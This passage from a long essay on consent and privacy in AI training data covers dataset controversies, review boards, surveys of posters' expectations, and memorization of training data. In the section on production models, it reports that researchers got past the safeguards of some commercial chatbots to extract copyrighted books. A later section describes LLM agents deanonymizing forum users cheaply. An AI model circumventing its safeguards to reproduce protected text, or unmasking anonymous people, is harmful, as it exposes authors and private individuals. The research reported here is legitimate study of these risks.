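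This case counts against the view that independent review can replace consent, because a board did review the research. The board seems to have accepted that the data would be safe without names. Zimmer concluded that boards need to understand this sort of research much better. That is a reason to improve them, but the students suffered the consequences of the board's inexperience.

### OkCupid profiles

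In May 2016 Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student in Denmark, and a collaborator posted a file on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid without asking them. The file contained usernames, ages, locations and answers to personal questions, including questions about sex and drugs. In a draft paper, the two argued that the data was already public and that they had merely put it in a more useful form.

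The problem is that the release put the data in a more useful form. Before it, someone curious about a colleague's sex life would have had to join OkCupid and come across his profile, but afterwards she could search a file for his username. Zimmer also objected in *Wired* that the software that collected the data had used an OkCupid account, so it could have copied profiles that people had chosen to show only to other account holders.

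Aarhus University, where Kirkegaard was studying, said he had not acted on its behalf. The website that hosted the file removed it after OkCupid made a copyright complaint, so the users got some protection from a company's legal claim but none from research ethics.

### A million Bluesky posts

The social network Bluesky broadcasts everything its users post in a public feed that any programmer can read. On November 26, 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets online, released a file of one million posts from the feed. According to 404 Media, the file showed who wrote each post and when, and van Strien intended it for machine learning research. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, a blog post, quotes the file's description, which ruled out using it to fake content or extract personal information about users.

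Hundreds of people replied in anger, and van Strien had deleted the file by the next day, as Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reported. He apologized, writing that his approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection."

The protest persuaded the one person who cared what users thought, but it also drew the attention of several people who didn't, and they posted bigger datasets. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found one with two million posts, one with eight million and one with 298 million, all with names attached. At least six more were on Hugging Face at the time. The person behind the largest one advised anyone who objected not to post.

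404 Media compared these files with an earlier research dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts, whose creators had removed identities and explained how people could ask to have their posts left out. A reviewer could easily have asked van Strien to do both. His stated purposes included studying reply networks and content moderation, and code numbers would have worked as well as usernames for most of that. Code numbers don't hide much if a search for the exact words brings up the original post, as the Harvard team's experience would suggest, but they would have made it harder to compile everything one person had written.

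### Big data and the missing human subject

In *Where Are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?* (2016), Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford explain why big data projects rarely reach a review board. The rules for review come from medicine, where harm usually results from what a researcher does to a patient. Data scientists often have no contact with the people in their data, and many were trained in fields whose researchers never saw themselves as studying people. Harm may come later, when someone combines one dataset with another, and nobody can foresee it from the original dataset alone. Metcalf and Crawford therefore criticize the assumption that a dataset is low-risk because it is already public.

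One of their examples is a 2016 study of Banksy, the anonymous British street artist. The researchers used geographic profiling, a method police developed to find serial criminals, to compare the locations of 140 artworks with addresses linked to a man whom a newspaper had named as Banksy. In an ethical note, they wrote that they had used only public data out of respect for the man's privacy. Under American rules, a project like this could avoid review even though its purpose was to identify one person.

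A model trained on web pages can harm someone by leaking their phone number, even if its developers have little interest in any one writer. That lack of interest makes it feel strange to call the writer a subject of their research. Metcalf and Crawford want researchers to develop a theory of what people are owed as the subjects of data, instead of stretching the category of research subject, which comes from medicine.

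Even researchers who study people closely often treat public data as needing no ethical discussion. Orrù reports an analysis by Wyke Stommel and Lynn de Rijk of 132 articles on how people write on social media and blogs. Two thirds did not discuss ethics at all, and those that defended their use of the posts mostly did so on the grounds that the posts were public. In most cases the researchers had removed the names of people they quoted, so they had evidently given some thought to ethics. The articles came from discourse analysis, which examines language in detail, and the proportion could be quite different in computer science.

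The Association of Internet Researchers, an academic society, has tried to improve this habit with guidelines that offer questions instead of fixed rules. First published in 2002 and revised twice, they give researchers questions to consider at each stage of a project, from collection to publication. The questions cover what people in a given setting expect, who could be harmed, and whether a quotation would lead a reader back to its author. The more vulnerable the people are, the greater the researcher's obligation to protect them. A study of a support group for anorexia therefore calls for more care than a study of film reviews, even if both sites are open to everyone.

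The third edition, *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* (2020), accepts that researchers often can't get consent from everyone in a large dataset. It suggests that they could wait and ask only the people whose posts they want to publish. Someone who analyzes a million posts and quotes twenty would write to twenty people. This is a sensible compromise for a scholarly article, but it doesn't help with a training dataset, because releasing one publishes every post in it. A developer could apply part of this idea by asking people whose names or styles its product will offer to imitate.

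### What review boards miss

Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they consider. This restriction makes some sense, because a board that could reject studies for their effects on public policy could suppress unwelcome findings. But it excludes most of what worries people about training. A board could protect the phone number on the designer's résumé, but it would have to ignore the chance that employers will use the resulting model to reject applicants like her. It would also have to ignore the harm to Ben, whom the police detain in Viljoen's example because of software trained on another man's tattoo.

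Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with a separate Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply for certain grants have to describe the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and what they will do about them. They get no money until a faculty panel is satisfied with the answers. In the review's first year, when it covered a large AI grant program, 58 percent of the researchers surveyed felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small and the researchers relied on the program for money, so this is only modest evidence that the panel prevented harm, but it does suggest that researchers will accept wider questions about risks to society.

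A second worry is that developers will end up reviewing themselves. University boards are not wholly independent either. A board of five needs only one member from outside the institution, and it decides by majority, so the other four can outvote the outsider. A company could set up its own board the same way, but its employees would be voting on a product that pays their salaries, and no law would require the company to follow the board's decisions. Commercial review boards also exist, mostly for drug trials, but their clients pay them. A company's board would be easier to trust if it published its decisions and an outside body chose some of its members.

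Scale is also a difficulty, because no committee can look through 12.8 billion pictures. Confirmed résumés make up roughly one in 94,000 of the images in CommonPool, so a reviewer who looked at 1,000 random pictures would have a chance of only about

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{94{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 1\%$$

of seeing even one. A board could instead require an audit like Hong and colleagues' before a dataset's release, which would be cheap compared with building the dataset.

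Approval also covers a particular project, but others can reuse the data after that project ends. LAION intended LAION-5B for research and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. Developers nevertheless trained the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen on parts of it. A board that had judged LAION-5B as a research project would have missed the risks of these later uses unless it had also considered who could download the dataset.

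Ploug objects that no committee knows enough about a person to weigh risks for her. This objection is weaker here than it was against assemblies, because a board that follows the waiver conditions approves only uses with so little risk that most people's particular values would hardly matter. Some people would still object to a harmless use, perhaps because they dislike the company, but a board applying the waiver does not consider their objection unless someone has asked them.

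### Who reviews training datasets now

Training datasets rarely need anyone's approval before release. Academic conferences come closest to a general system of review. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors whether and how they had obtained consent from the people whose data they used. Authors could answer no if they gave a reason, and reviewers could refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. NeurIPS accepted the paper on CommonPool in 2023, although the curators had not notified the people whose data it contained. Conference review also comes late. CommonPool had been available to download since April of that year, months before the paper was accepted.

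Universities mostly apply the Common Rule or their country's equivalent, under which a project that uses only public data often needs no full review. Stanford's panel covers projects that apply to participating grant programs, so a researcher with other funding can avoid it.

Companies choose their own procedures. After protests over its experiment on emotions, Facebook set up an internal process for reviewing research, with a standing committee of employees for difficult cases. BigScience, a large volunteer collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022, went further with the data for its language model BLOOM. Its members wrote an ethical charter, set up groups on data governance and privacy, and chose many of the sources by hand. Even so, 38 percent of the training data came from a collection built on Common Crawl, because the hand-picked sources did not contain enough text.

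Hosting sites have more practical power than any of these bodies. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool and hosted the copied Bluesky posts, could require an outside check before accepting a dataset of personal material. This requirement would apply to companies, students and pranksters, though anyone turned away could still put the files on another site.

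## What people who post online expect and accept

The argument from publication assumes that people who post something accept that strangers will learn from it. Contextual integrity depends on what people find acceptable in the setting where they posted. Researchers can study both by asking people, but they need to ask separately what people expect and what they accept.

### Surveys about public posts

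Academics who study social media faced questions about consent before AI developers did. In 2018 Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published a survey of 268 Twitter users about research on public tweets. Most had not known researchers used tweets, and most thought researchers should ask permission first. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research and what it was about, so someone might welcome a study of earthquakes but refuse one of depression.

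*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry staff who work on AI. Respondents said whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent." Among the public, 90 percent were against this and 4 percent in favour. Practitioners were less opposed, but 64 percent were still against a practice that is routine in their field, and 31 percent were in favour.

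The 90 percent figure is probably too high for the population as a whole. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university mailing lists, Reddit and a site where people fill in each other's surveys, and people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to volunteer. Most respondents lived in Europe, and over half were Millennials. The public respondents were also more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, with 10 percent holding a favourable view, against 17 percent in a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 Americans.

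The wording of the question also affects how the result can be interpreted. Loakman and Lin discuss the result as a judgment about copyrighted material, but their question did not mention copyright, so some respondents may have been thinking about privacy or payment. "Explicit informed consent" is also the most demanding kind of permission, so someone who would be satisfied with a clear notice and a working opt-out might well have answered no.

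Practitioners may be more accepting because they know more about training or because they earn their living from it, a possible conflict of interest that Loakman and Lin raise. About 30 percent of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. General technical knowledge therefore does not seem to make people more accepting.

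In a much larger poll, YouGov (2024) asked 12,841 American adults whether companies should be allowed to train on the open internet, "which includes large amounts of copyrighted data." No answer got more than 44 percent, so opponents were not a majority, even though the mention of copyright might have encouraged people to say no. The question did not mention consent, which may explain part of the difference from Loakman and Lin's result.

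In spring 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prepared to train its models on Europeans' public posts, comments and photos, including old ones (Hamburg data protection authority, 2025). The privacy group noyb then paid the Gallup Institute to survey a representative sample of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. According to noyb (2025), 7 percent wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, and about 27 percent had not heard of the plans. Only 40 percent of Instagram users remembered the in-app notice, and 39 percent of Facebook users remembered the e-mail.

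The survey's sample is much better than Loakman and Lin's, but noyb was considering a class action against Meta and had an interest in a low number. The question was also about what people wanted, and people who don't care either way are unlikely to say they want a company to train on their holiday pictures. The other 93 percent therefore probably include many people who are indifferent. The survey shows that few people were keen, but not how many would have refused.

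It also shows that people can expect a use without accepting it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a Cologne court that considered Meta's plans reasoned that users could expect training on anything they entered from 26 June 2024 onwards. About 73 percent of the German users had heard of the plans, but only roughly a tenth as many wanted them to go ahead. It is harder to argue that people who posted years earlier even expected this use.

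In a telephone survey of 1,500 Canadian residents conducted for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) in early 2025, 42 percent said they were "extremely concerned" about the use of their personal information to train AI systems. The margin of error was 2.5 points. But personal information includes medical and bank records, so the result may not apply to public posts such as restaurant reviews.

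A poll about government monitoring, rather than AI training, shows that publishing something does change what people accept. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked 1,003 American citizens when the government may monitor different kinds of information. For public social media posts, 17 percent said always and 19 percent said never. For private messages, 6 percent said always and 29 percent said never. In both cases, just over half said monitoring was acceptable only when the person was under investigation for a crime. Placing such a condition on the use of posts that anyone can read is roughly what contextual integrity predicts.

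Small studies help explain such answers. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews to describe the "reluctant data contributor," who would withdraw from training datasets if given the information and the chance. One interviewee had realized that her research blogs were now training data and felt that she could avoid this only by leaving her online community. Some interviewees were predicting what other people would want, which is weaker evidence than their own wishes. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) reports a small survey about models that write code. People whose code had been used for training stressed opt-in consent, even though many programmers publish code so that others can reuse it.

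### How a vignette experiment separates the reasons

If people are asked in a survey whether Meta may train AI on their photos, those who say no could be objecting to Meta, to AI or to not being asked. A factorial vignette survey separates these reasons. Researchers write a short scenario in which information is shared, then randomly vary details such as who receives it and what it is used for. Each participant rates many versions.

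Suppose the stories are about résumés, the recipient is either a university or an advertiser, and the applicant either gave permission or did not. Here are invented average ratings, where 100 means entirely acceptable:

| Recipient | Asked first | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| University | 70 | 40 |
| Advertiser | 60 | 30 |

Stories with consent average 65 and stories without it average 35, so consent adds 30 points. The university averages 55 and the advertiser 45, so the recipient makes a difference of 10. Because chance filled the blanks, stories with consent involved universities about as often as stories without it, and the type of recipient cannot explain the 30 points. With more blanks, researchers estimate all the effects together:

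$$\text{rating}_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{recipient}}+\beta_{\text{purpose}}+\beta_{\text{consent}}+\beta_{\text{anonymity}}+u_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $i$ indexes participants and $j$ indexes stories. Each $\beta$ after the first is the change in rating when one detail of the story differs from a chosen baseline. The term $u_i$ is how generous or strict participant $i$ is overall, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining noise.

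Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used this method with 300 American users of ChatGPT. In each story, someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The stories varied the recipient (seven options), its location (three), the purpose (eight), which conversations were shared, whether the participant had consented, whether the data was anonymous and whether identifying details had been removed. There were too many combinations for one person to rate, so each participant rated how appropriate and how concerning 30 random stories were, for a total of 9,000 ratings on each question.

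Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made the sharing more acceptable to participants. The other factors had no detectable effect, including whether the sharing involved a hospital or a big technology company, and whether its purpose was to train future AI models or to fight terrorism.

This result fits poorly with contextual integrity, which holds that recipients matter a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, or that they draw distinctions the stories did not include. Participants who read thirty similar paragraphs may also have started to skim for the sentence about consent. An earlier experiment, whose design Tran and colleagues adapted, had a different result. In 2021 Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton asked American Facebook users about research on their posts and found that the purpose, the type of content, the researcher's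 field and whether people knew about the collection all mattered.

The difference may come from the data itself. People tell chatbots things they would not post, and 82 percent of Tran and colleagues' participants considered their conversations sensitive, more than said so of their social media posts. A chatbot company can also easily ask its users for permission, unlike CommonPool's curators. Removing names protects a chat better than a public post, because searching for a post's wording can reveal who wrote it. The finding that safeguards matter may well apply to public posts, but the finding that purposes don't matter is much less likely to.

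Vignettes also measure trade-offs badly. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) makes this point about airline passenger screening, where the public might accept some false alarms but not too many. A five-point scale is too coarse to find that limit, and an ordinary vignette does not make people weigh false alarms against the benefits of screening. The same problems would arise in asking how many leaked phone numbers people would accept in exchange for a better model.

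### What people do

Actions may be a better guide to what people accept than answers to a questionnaire. Nearly half of Tran and colleagues' participants had discussed health with ChatGPT and more than a third had discussed their finances, despite their stated worries. This may mean that they don't mind very much, or only that they found the advice worth the risk. Someone who accepts a risk to get advice hasn't agreed to every later use of what she said. Participants also rejected the offer of a $200-a-month subscription in return for giving a chatbot access to their e-mails, search history or devices, although the offer was hypothetical.

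*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 artists recruited through professional networks and online groups, and more than 97 percent wanted a way to block AI crawlers from their sites. The researchers also examined over 1,100 artists' websites. Most of these artists used hosts that did not let them edit robots.txt, and among those who could, fewer than 17 percent had used it to tell AI crawlers to stay away. Unfamiliarity with the file probably explains this better than indifference, since 59 percent of the surveyed artists had never heard of it and some who had did not know how to change it. Of those surveyed, 83 percent had taken other steps in response to AI, such as posting less work or altering their images with software that confuses image generators.

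Low opt-out rates are weak evidence that people accept training. *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026), by the American privacy organization EPIC, describes how much time and money it can take to reduce one's data footprint. Eight of the ten most popular social media platforms turned on AI training by default, according to a study by the software company Surfshark that PPC Land reported in 2026. High opt-out rates can also mislead. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) points out that opt-out signals often come from platforms' default settings, so a refusal may be the platform's choice and not the author's.

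People's behaviour is better evidence of what they accept when they know about the use and can easily respond. In the Unsplash case, photographers had already released their pictures under a licence that allowed commercial reuse. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* reports that those whose work entered the AI dataset still cut their monthly uploads by about 40 percent. Their activity on Instagram did not change in the same way, so they had not simply lost interest in photography. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as those with only one. Releasing work under a licence that permits reuse does not seem to mean that people accept AI training.

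In July 2026 Meta launched a tool that let anyone make AI images from the photos on public Instagram accounts, and withdrew that feature three days later after users objected. They were objecting to other users making images from their photos, which is easier to see and resent than the use of those photos for training.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected complaints on a much larger scale, using a language model to find about 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. One category covers people who discovered that companies were training on their data. Some wrote of "horror," and many said opting out was difficult, for example because an update had reset their choice.

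The numbers call for caution, because two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had labelled as harms and found that 30 percent were not. Reddit users are also younger and more often male and American than the public, and a collection of complaints leaves out people who are content. The team reused the posts without asking the people who wrote them, and acknowledged that public availability isn't consent. It paraphrased quotations so that nobody could search for them, released only summaries, and used a service that guaranteed not to train on the posts.

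When given the choice in a laboratory experiment, most participants agreed to let their decisions in a bargaining game train an AI. Most also chose not to read what this would involve, so their agreement fell short of informed consent.

### Whether a majority can settle the question

If a new use of people's data needs new permission, a poll cannot replace each person's permission. Even if 90 percent of designers were happy to have models trained on their résumés, a company would still have to ask the others, and if 90 percent refused, it could still use the résumés of those who agreed.

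Surveys carry more weight under contextual integrity because norms belong to a group. But a group can approve of something unfair to a few of its members. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 41 percent of Americans found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of people with mental illness, and 38 percent did not. That gap is within the margin of error, but even a larger difference would not make the monitoring fair. Researchers would have to ask the people being monitored whether they object and why.

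People's reasons for objecting also matter when their posts are used for training. Some may object because they believe that a model stores their posts and can repeat them to anyone. If this is false for most posts, their objection is weaker, though they may have other reasons, such as not wanting to help a company they dislike. A reviewer who cannot contact the people who wrote the posts could still use a survey to estimate how many would refuse. If a large share would, that is a good reason to require notice and a way to opt out.

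The surveys weaken the argument that people who post publicly have accepted AI training just by posting. Even allowing for poor samples and leading questions, too many of them say they have not. Defenders of open reuse can still argue that training, like reading, is permissible without the poster's acceptance.

### A study that would settle the factual part

A better study would start with a random sample of a platform's public posts from different years instead of recruiting volunteers. With the platform's help, researchers could contact the people who wrote the posts, show each person their own post, and ask whether they had expected it to be used to train AI when they wrote it and whether they accept that use now. A vignette experiment could then vary the developer, the purpose, the safeguards and the chance that the model would reproduce the post.

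After that, each author would make a real choice that the platform would honour. For a random half, the post would stay available for training unless they withdrew it. For the others, it would stay out of training unless they gave permission. If 20 percent of the first group withdrew and 10 percent of the second gave permission, then roughly 20 percent of authors would care enough to refuse, 10 percent would care enough to agree, and the other 70 percent would keep whichever default they were given. Today's opt-out figures cannot separate these groups because they come from only one default.

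The researchers would also have to follow up with a sample of the people who did not reply, since they may differ from those who did. The researchers would still miss the designer's manager, because he posted nothing. They could find people like him only through other people's posts, and calling his number on the designer's résumé would be another use of his information that he never agreed to.

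## What a trained model keeps of the data

The argument from publication compares training with reading, so it is weaker if a model can recite a page rather than only learn general things from it. Researchers can test how often models recite pages they were trained on.

CommonPool's curators built the dataset to train CLIP, which only matches pictures with captions and so can't output the text of a résumé it was trained on. If a developer instead copied the text out of a picture of a résumé and trained a language model on it, that model might reproduce the text.

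### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage if its parameters hold it in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. Cooper (2026) stresses the difference in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, because a model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract. Researchers usually measure memorization by extraction, so they tend to underestimate it.

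Counting coincidental matches can also overstate how much a model has memorized. Almost any model will complete "I look forward to hearing from" with "you", whichever letters it trained on. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), or about 37 English words.

In the standard test, researchers give a model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so one try can miss a passage that the next try would produce. A better measure is the chance of getting the exact passage, which is the product of the chances of its tokens:

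$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model produces the correct token at position $t$, given that all the earlier ones were correct. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the probability $p$ of producing a whole 50-token passage is about 0.61. At 0.90 per token, $p$ is only about 0.005, or one try in 200. For an even chance, each token needs a probability of about $0.5^{1/50}\approx 0.986$. A model that merely writes good English seldom assigns such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row, so a high $p$ is good evidence of memorization.

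### Books that models can recite

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tested a passage starting about every ten characters through each book and counted it as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1 percent. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training.

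Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book when given the first few words.

The table gives the share of two books that lies in passages with at least a 1 percent chance of exact reproduction. All three models trained on Books3.

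| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey, the author of *Sandman Slim*, sued Meta over AI training. Copyright suits like his concern particular works, so a court can learn little about the work in dispute from an average over a whole collection. For example, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize 0.1 to 10 percent of their training sequences.

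Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. In their best single runs, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without a workaround, but the team first had to overcome safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

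In most of its attempts on other copyrighted books, the team recovered 10 percent or less of the text. It recovered nothing from any model for the romance novel *The Duchess War* or for a novel published after all four models had finished training. The team used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are now out of date, but their successors may keep as much or more, since larger models generally memorize more.

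*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported recovering much more, up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, from models that its researchers had trained further on other books. Cooper disputes that figure because it counts matches as short as five words, which could include a phrase like "two cups on the table." The prompts also summarized each passage in order, often in the book's own phrases, and the researchers pooled 100 attempts at every passage. He accepts that some of the matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were real. Cooper's own work uses a rival method, but his objection is convincing because nobody ran the same test on books the models had never seen.

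ITIF's claim that models do not store documents in a retrievable form is false for a model that can recite *1984*. Lemley and Casey's argument that developers want only the facts and ideas in a work is also harder to apply to such a model, whatever its developer wanted.

### Why a forum reply leaves less behind

Each copy of a passage in the training data adjusts the model's parameters toward predicting the same words. People have posted lines from *Harry Potter* on thousands of pages, so training pushes the model toward those lines repeatedly. The boiler reply probably appears once, and the adjustments for billions of other texts blur whatever effect it had. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), repetition is one of the strongest influences on memorization. Larger models also memorize more, and researchers extract more memorized text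 when they give the model a longer opening from the passage.

In the study of 200 books, Microsoft's Phi 4 model could reproduce quotations that appeared in one of the books, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, so the model had presumably learned these passages from the many other pages that quote them.

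Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models repeat training data when nobody is trying to extract it. They used three models whose entire training data is public, so they could check every output against it. When the models continued everyday sentences, fewer than 1 percent of the outputs shared 50 or more consecutive tokens with the training data. When the models continued the openings of real training documents, 9 to 14 percent did, though mostly by repeating a different document. The models reproduced the true continuation only 1 to 2 percent of the time.

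One model, OLMo 3, produced such a match in 41 percent of its outputs when given no prompt. Most of the long matches that the team inspected were coding exercises and other code, and the other models often produced licences and standard notices. But in 6.6 percent of its unprompted outputs, a model called Comma repeated a long passage that occurred only once in its training data. The team tested models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and that training could raise or lower these rates.

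Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, go further and call the risk of verbatim repetition "overrated," especially for text that occurs fewer than four times in the main body of training data. They think the risk is greater in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train on much smaller datasets and repeat them more often. Their view fits the boiler reply well but doesn't fit best-selling novels, and they may underestimate the risk for short personal details.

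### Phone numbers and e-mail addresses

The 50-token standard serves only to rule out coincidence, so researchers can use other checks for personal details. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but a model is very unlikely to produce ten particular digits by chance.

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested Pythia-6.9B, a fairly small open model, on 500 documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each document contained a real e-mail address or phone number, and the model had 32 tries to produce it when given the text just before it. For 83 documents, or 16.6 percent, the model produced the exact detail and did not also produce it after unrelated text, a check that excluded addresses the model gives out in any context. The rate was 21.3 percent for e-mail addresses and 9.5 percent for phone numbers. It was 12.1 percent in ordinary prose and about three times as high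 in code and similar files. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, found that the same model repeated 13.6 percent of 483 personal details exactly.

These rates are much higher than those for whole passages, but the test favours the attacker, since someone who has the line just before the designer's phone number probably has her résumé already. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) suggests that recovering personal information depends largely on such clues. Its tests of a small multilingual model recovered only a few addresses, mostly from prompts that already gave strong hints, and no phone numbers in most languages.

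Attackers can sometimes extract personal data without already knowing any of it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, an older open model, produced 374 distinct e-mail addresses from its training data when given 5,000 blank e-mail headers. The addresses came from the e-mails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, where the same addresses appear in many messages, so repetition is again part of the explanation.

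Removing duplicate documents before training may not do much to stop a model from leaking personal details. Maricato compared two versions of a Pythia model, one trained on data without near-duplicate documents, and found no significant difference in how often they leaked such details. His test could have missed a small improvement. Another likely reason is that a person's address can appear in many documents that aren't duplicates of each other.

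Nobody can promise the designer that a model will never give out her phone number or her former manager's. A developer who removes contact details before training loses very little, since the model doesn't need them to learn how people write résumés. This supports the conditions that a review board or a contextual integrity evaluation would probably set for the laboratory using CommonPool.

### Testing posts that appear only once

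Most extraction studies use famous books or random passages, so cases like the boiler reply are largely untested. A good test would compare posts that the developer knows appear only once in the training data with posts written on the same forum after training ended. If the model reproduces the old posts no more often than the new ones, it is only predicting how people on that forum write.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with Wikipedia in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74 percent of the training passages and 0.02 percent of the later ones, a single passage. When it had to reproduce only ten tokens, the rates were 7.54 and about 1.8 percent, so roughly a quarter of the apparent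 memorization was ordinary predictability. They did not separate passages by how many copies existed, which the forum test would have to do.

One group of researchers distinguishes what a model has memorized from what anyone could realistically extract from it. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent was likely to be extracted within 100,000 tries per passage. Extracting some of the rest would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. A designer has little reason to fear memorized work that nobody can extract, though someone who objects to a company using her work at all may object to its being memorized too.

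An audit that recovered none of 3,000 sampled posts would still leave some doubt. If 0.1 percent of posts were recoverable, the chance of that result would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 percent. The auditor could therefore say with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, but in a collection of a billion posts that could still affect almost a million people. Phone numbers and addresses would need a separate sample because they leak at different rates.

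Outside researchers can run this test only on the few models whose training data is public. Companies with commercial models could run it themselves or let an auditor do it. If they found that a model almost never reproduces posts that appear only once in its training data, the argument from publication would be much stronger for ordinary writing. If the rate were high, the model would be republishing what people wrote, and defenders of the argument would need to justify that as well as the learning.

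### Inference without copying

A model can also reveal things about people without repeating their words. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts, with up to 85 percent accuracy. A man who complains about roadworks on his tram line and mentions his daughter's first week at school has revealed roughly where he lives and how old he is, though he may only have meant to complain. A model that has seen little about someone may also make up details. It could give a wrong address for the designer, for example, which would not violate her privacy but might cause trouble for whoever lives there.

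Inference of this kind can identify the person behind an anonymous account. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarize each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the users (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the others. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

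People who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to find than most anonymous users, because they are not hiding. In a harder test, the team tried to match the accounts of Reddit users across different film communities. At a setting where 99 percent of guesses were right, the team's method found only 2.8 percent of the matches, and an older method found none. The models make the work cheap enough to do to thousands of people instead of a few, though the team does not think they notice anything that a skilled investigator would miss.

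Mireshghallah and Li think that privacy research has neglected the harm from models that infer personal traits or gather scattered facts about someone. They classified 1,322 papers from leading conferences and found that 92 percent dealt with either leaks of training data or the protection of users' conversations. In one of their examples of the neglected harm, an AI research tool found the name of a person's cat, a common answer to security questions, in a comment hidden in a web page's code.

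This evidence supports Orrù's distinction between data and information. The Hacker News posts were all public, but the fact that a particular person had written them was new information, which someone who posts anonymously has deliberately withheld. Ploug's right not to be profiled would cover this use. Giving the name to an employer or a stalker would also violate contextual integrity.

It is a weaker argument against training, because the agent read the posts when it searched for their author, and could have done so even if its developer had left them out of the training data. A Hacker News user who refused to let anyone train on her comments would therefore be no safer from this sort of search, just as Ben's refusal would not have protected him from software trained on Adam's tattoo. Only rules about what people may do with a finished model would help her, the kind of regulation ITIF prefers.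 But ITIF's proposed ban on disclosing non-public personal information might not cover her case, since the agent used only public pages.

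## Whether copyright law requires permission to train

The graphic designer owned the copyright in her résumé's text and layout as soon as she saved the file, even if she never registered it or knew she had it. A developer who downloads the résumé for training makes a full copy, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Copyright law's default rule is therefore close to the view that a new use needs new permission, and most of the litigation over AI concerns the exceptions to that rule.

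American judges mostly apply one flexible exception, fair use, case by case. European legislators wrote narrower exceptions in advance, including one that lets a developer copy until the owner objects.

### What copyright covers

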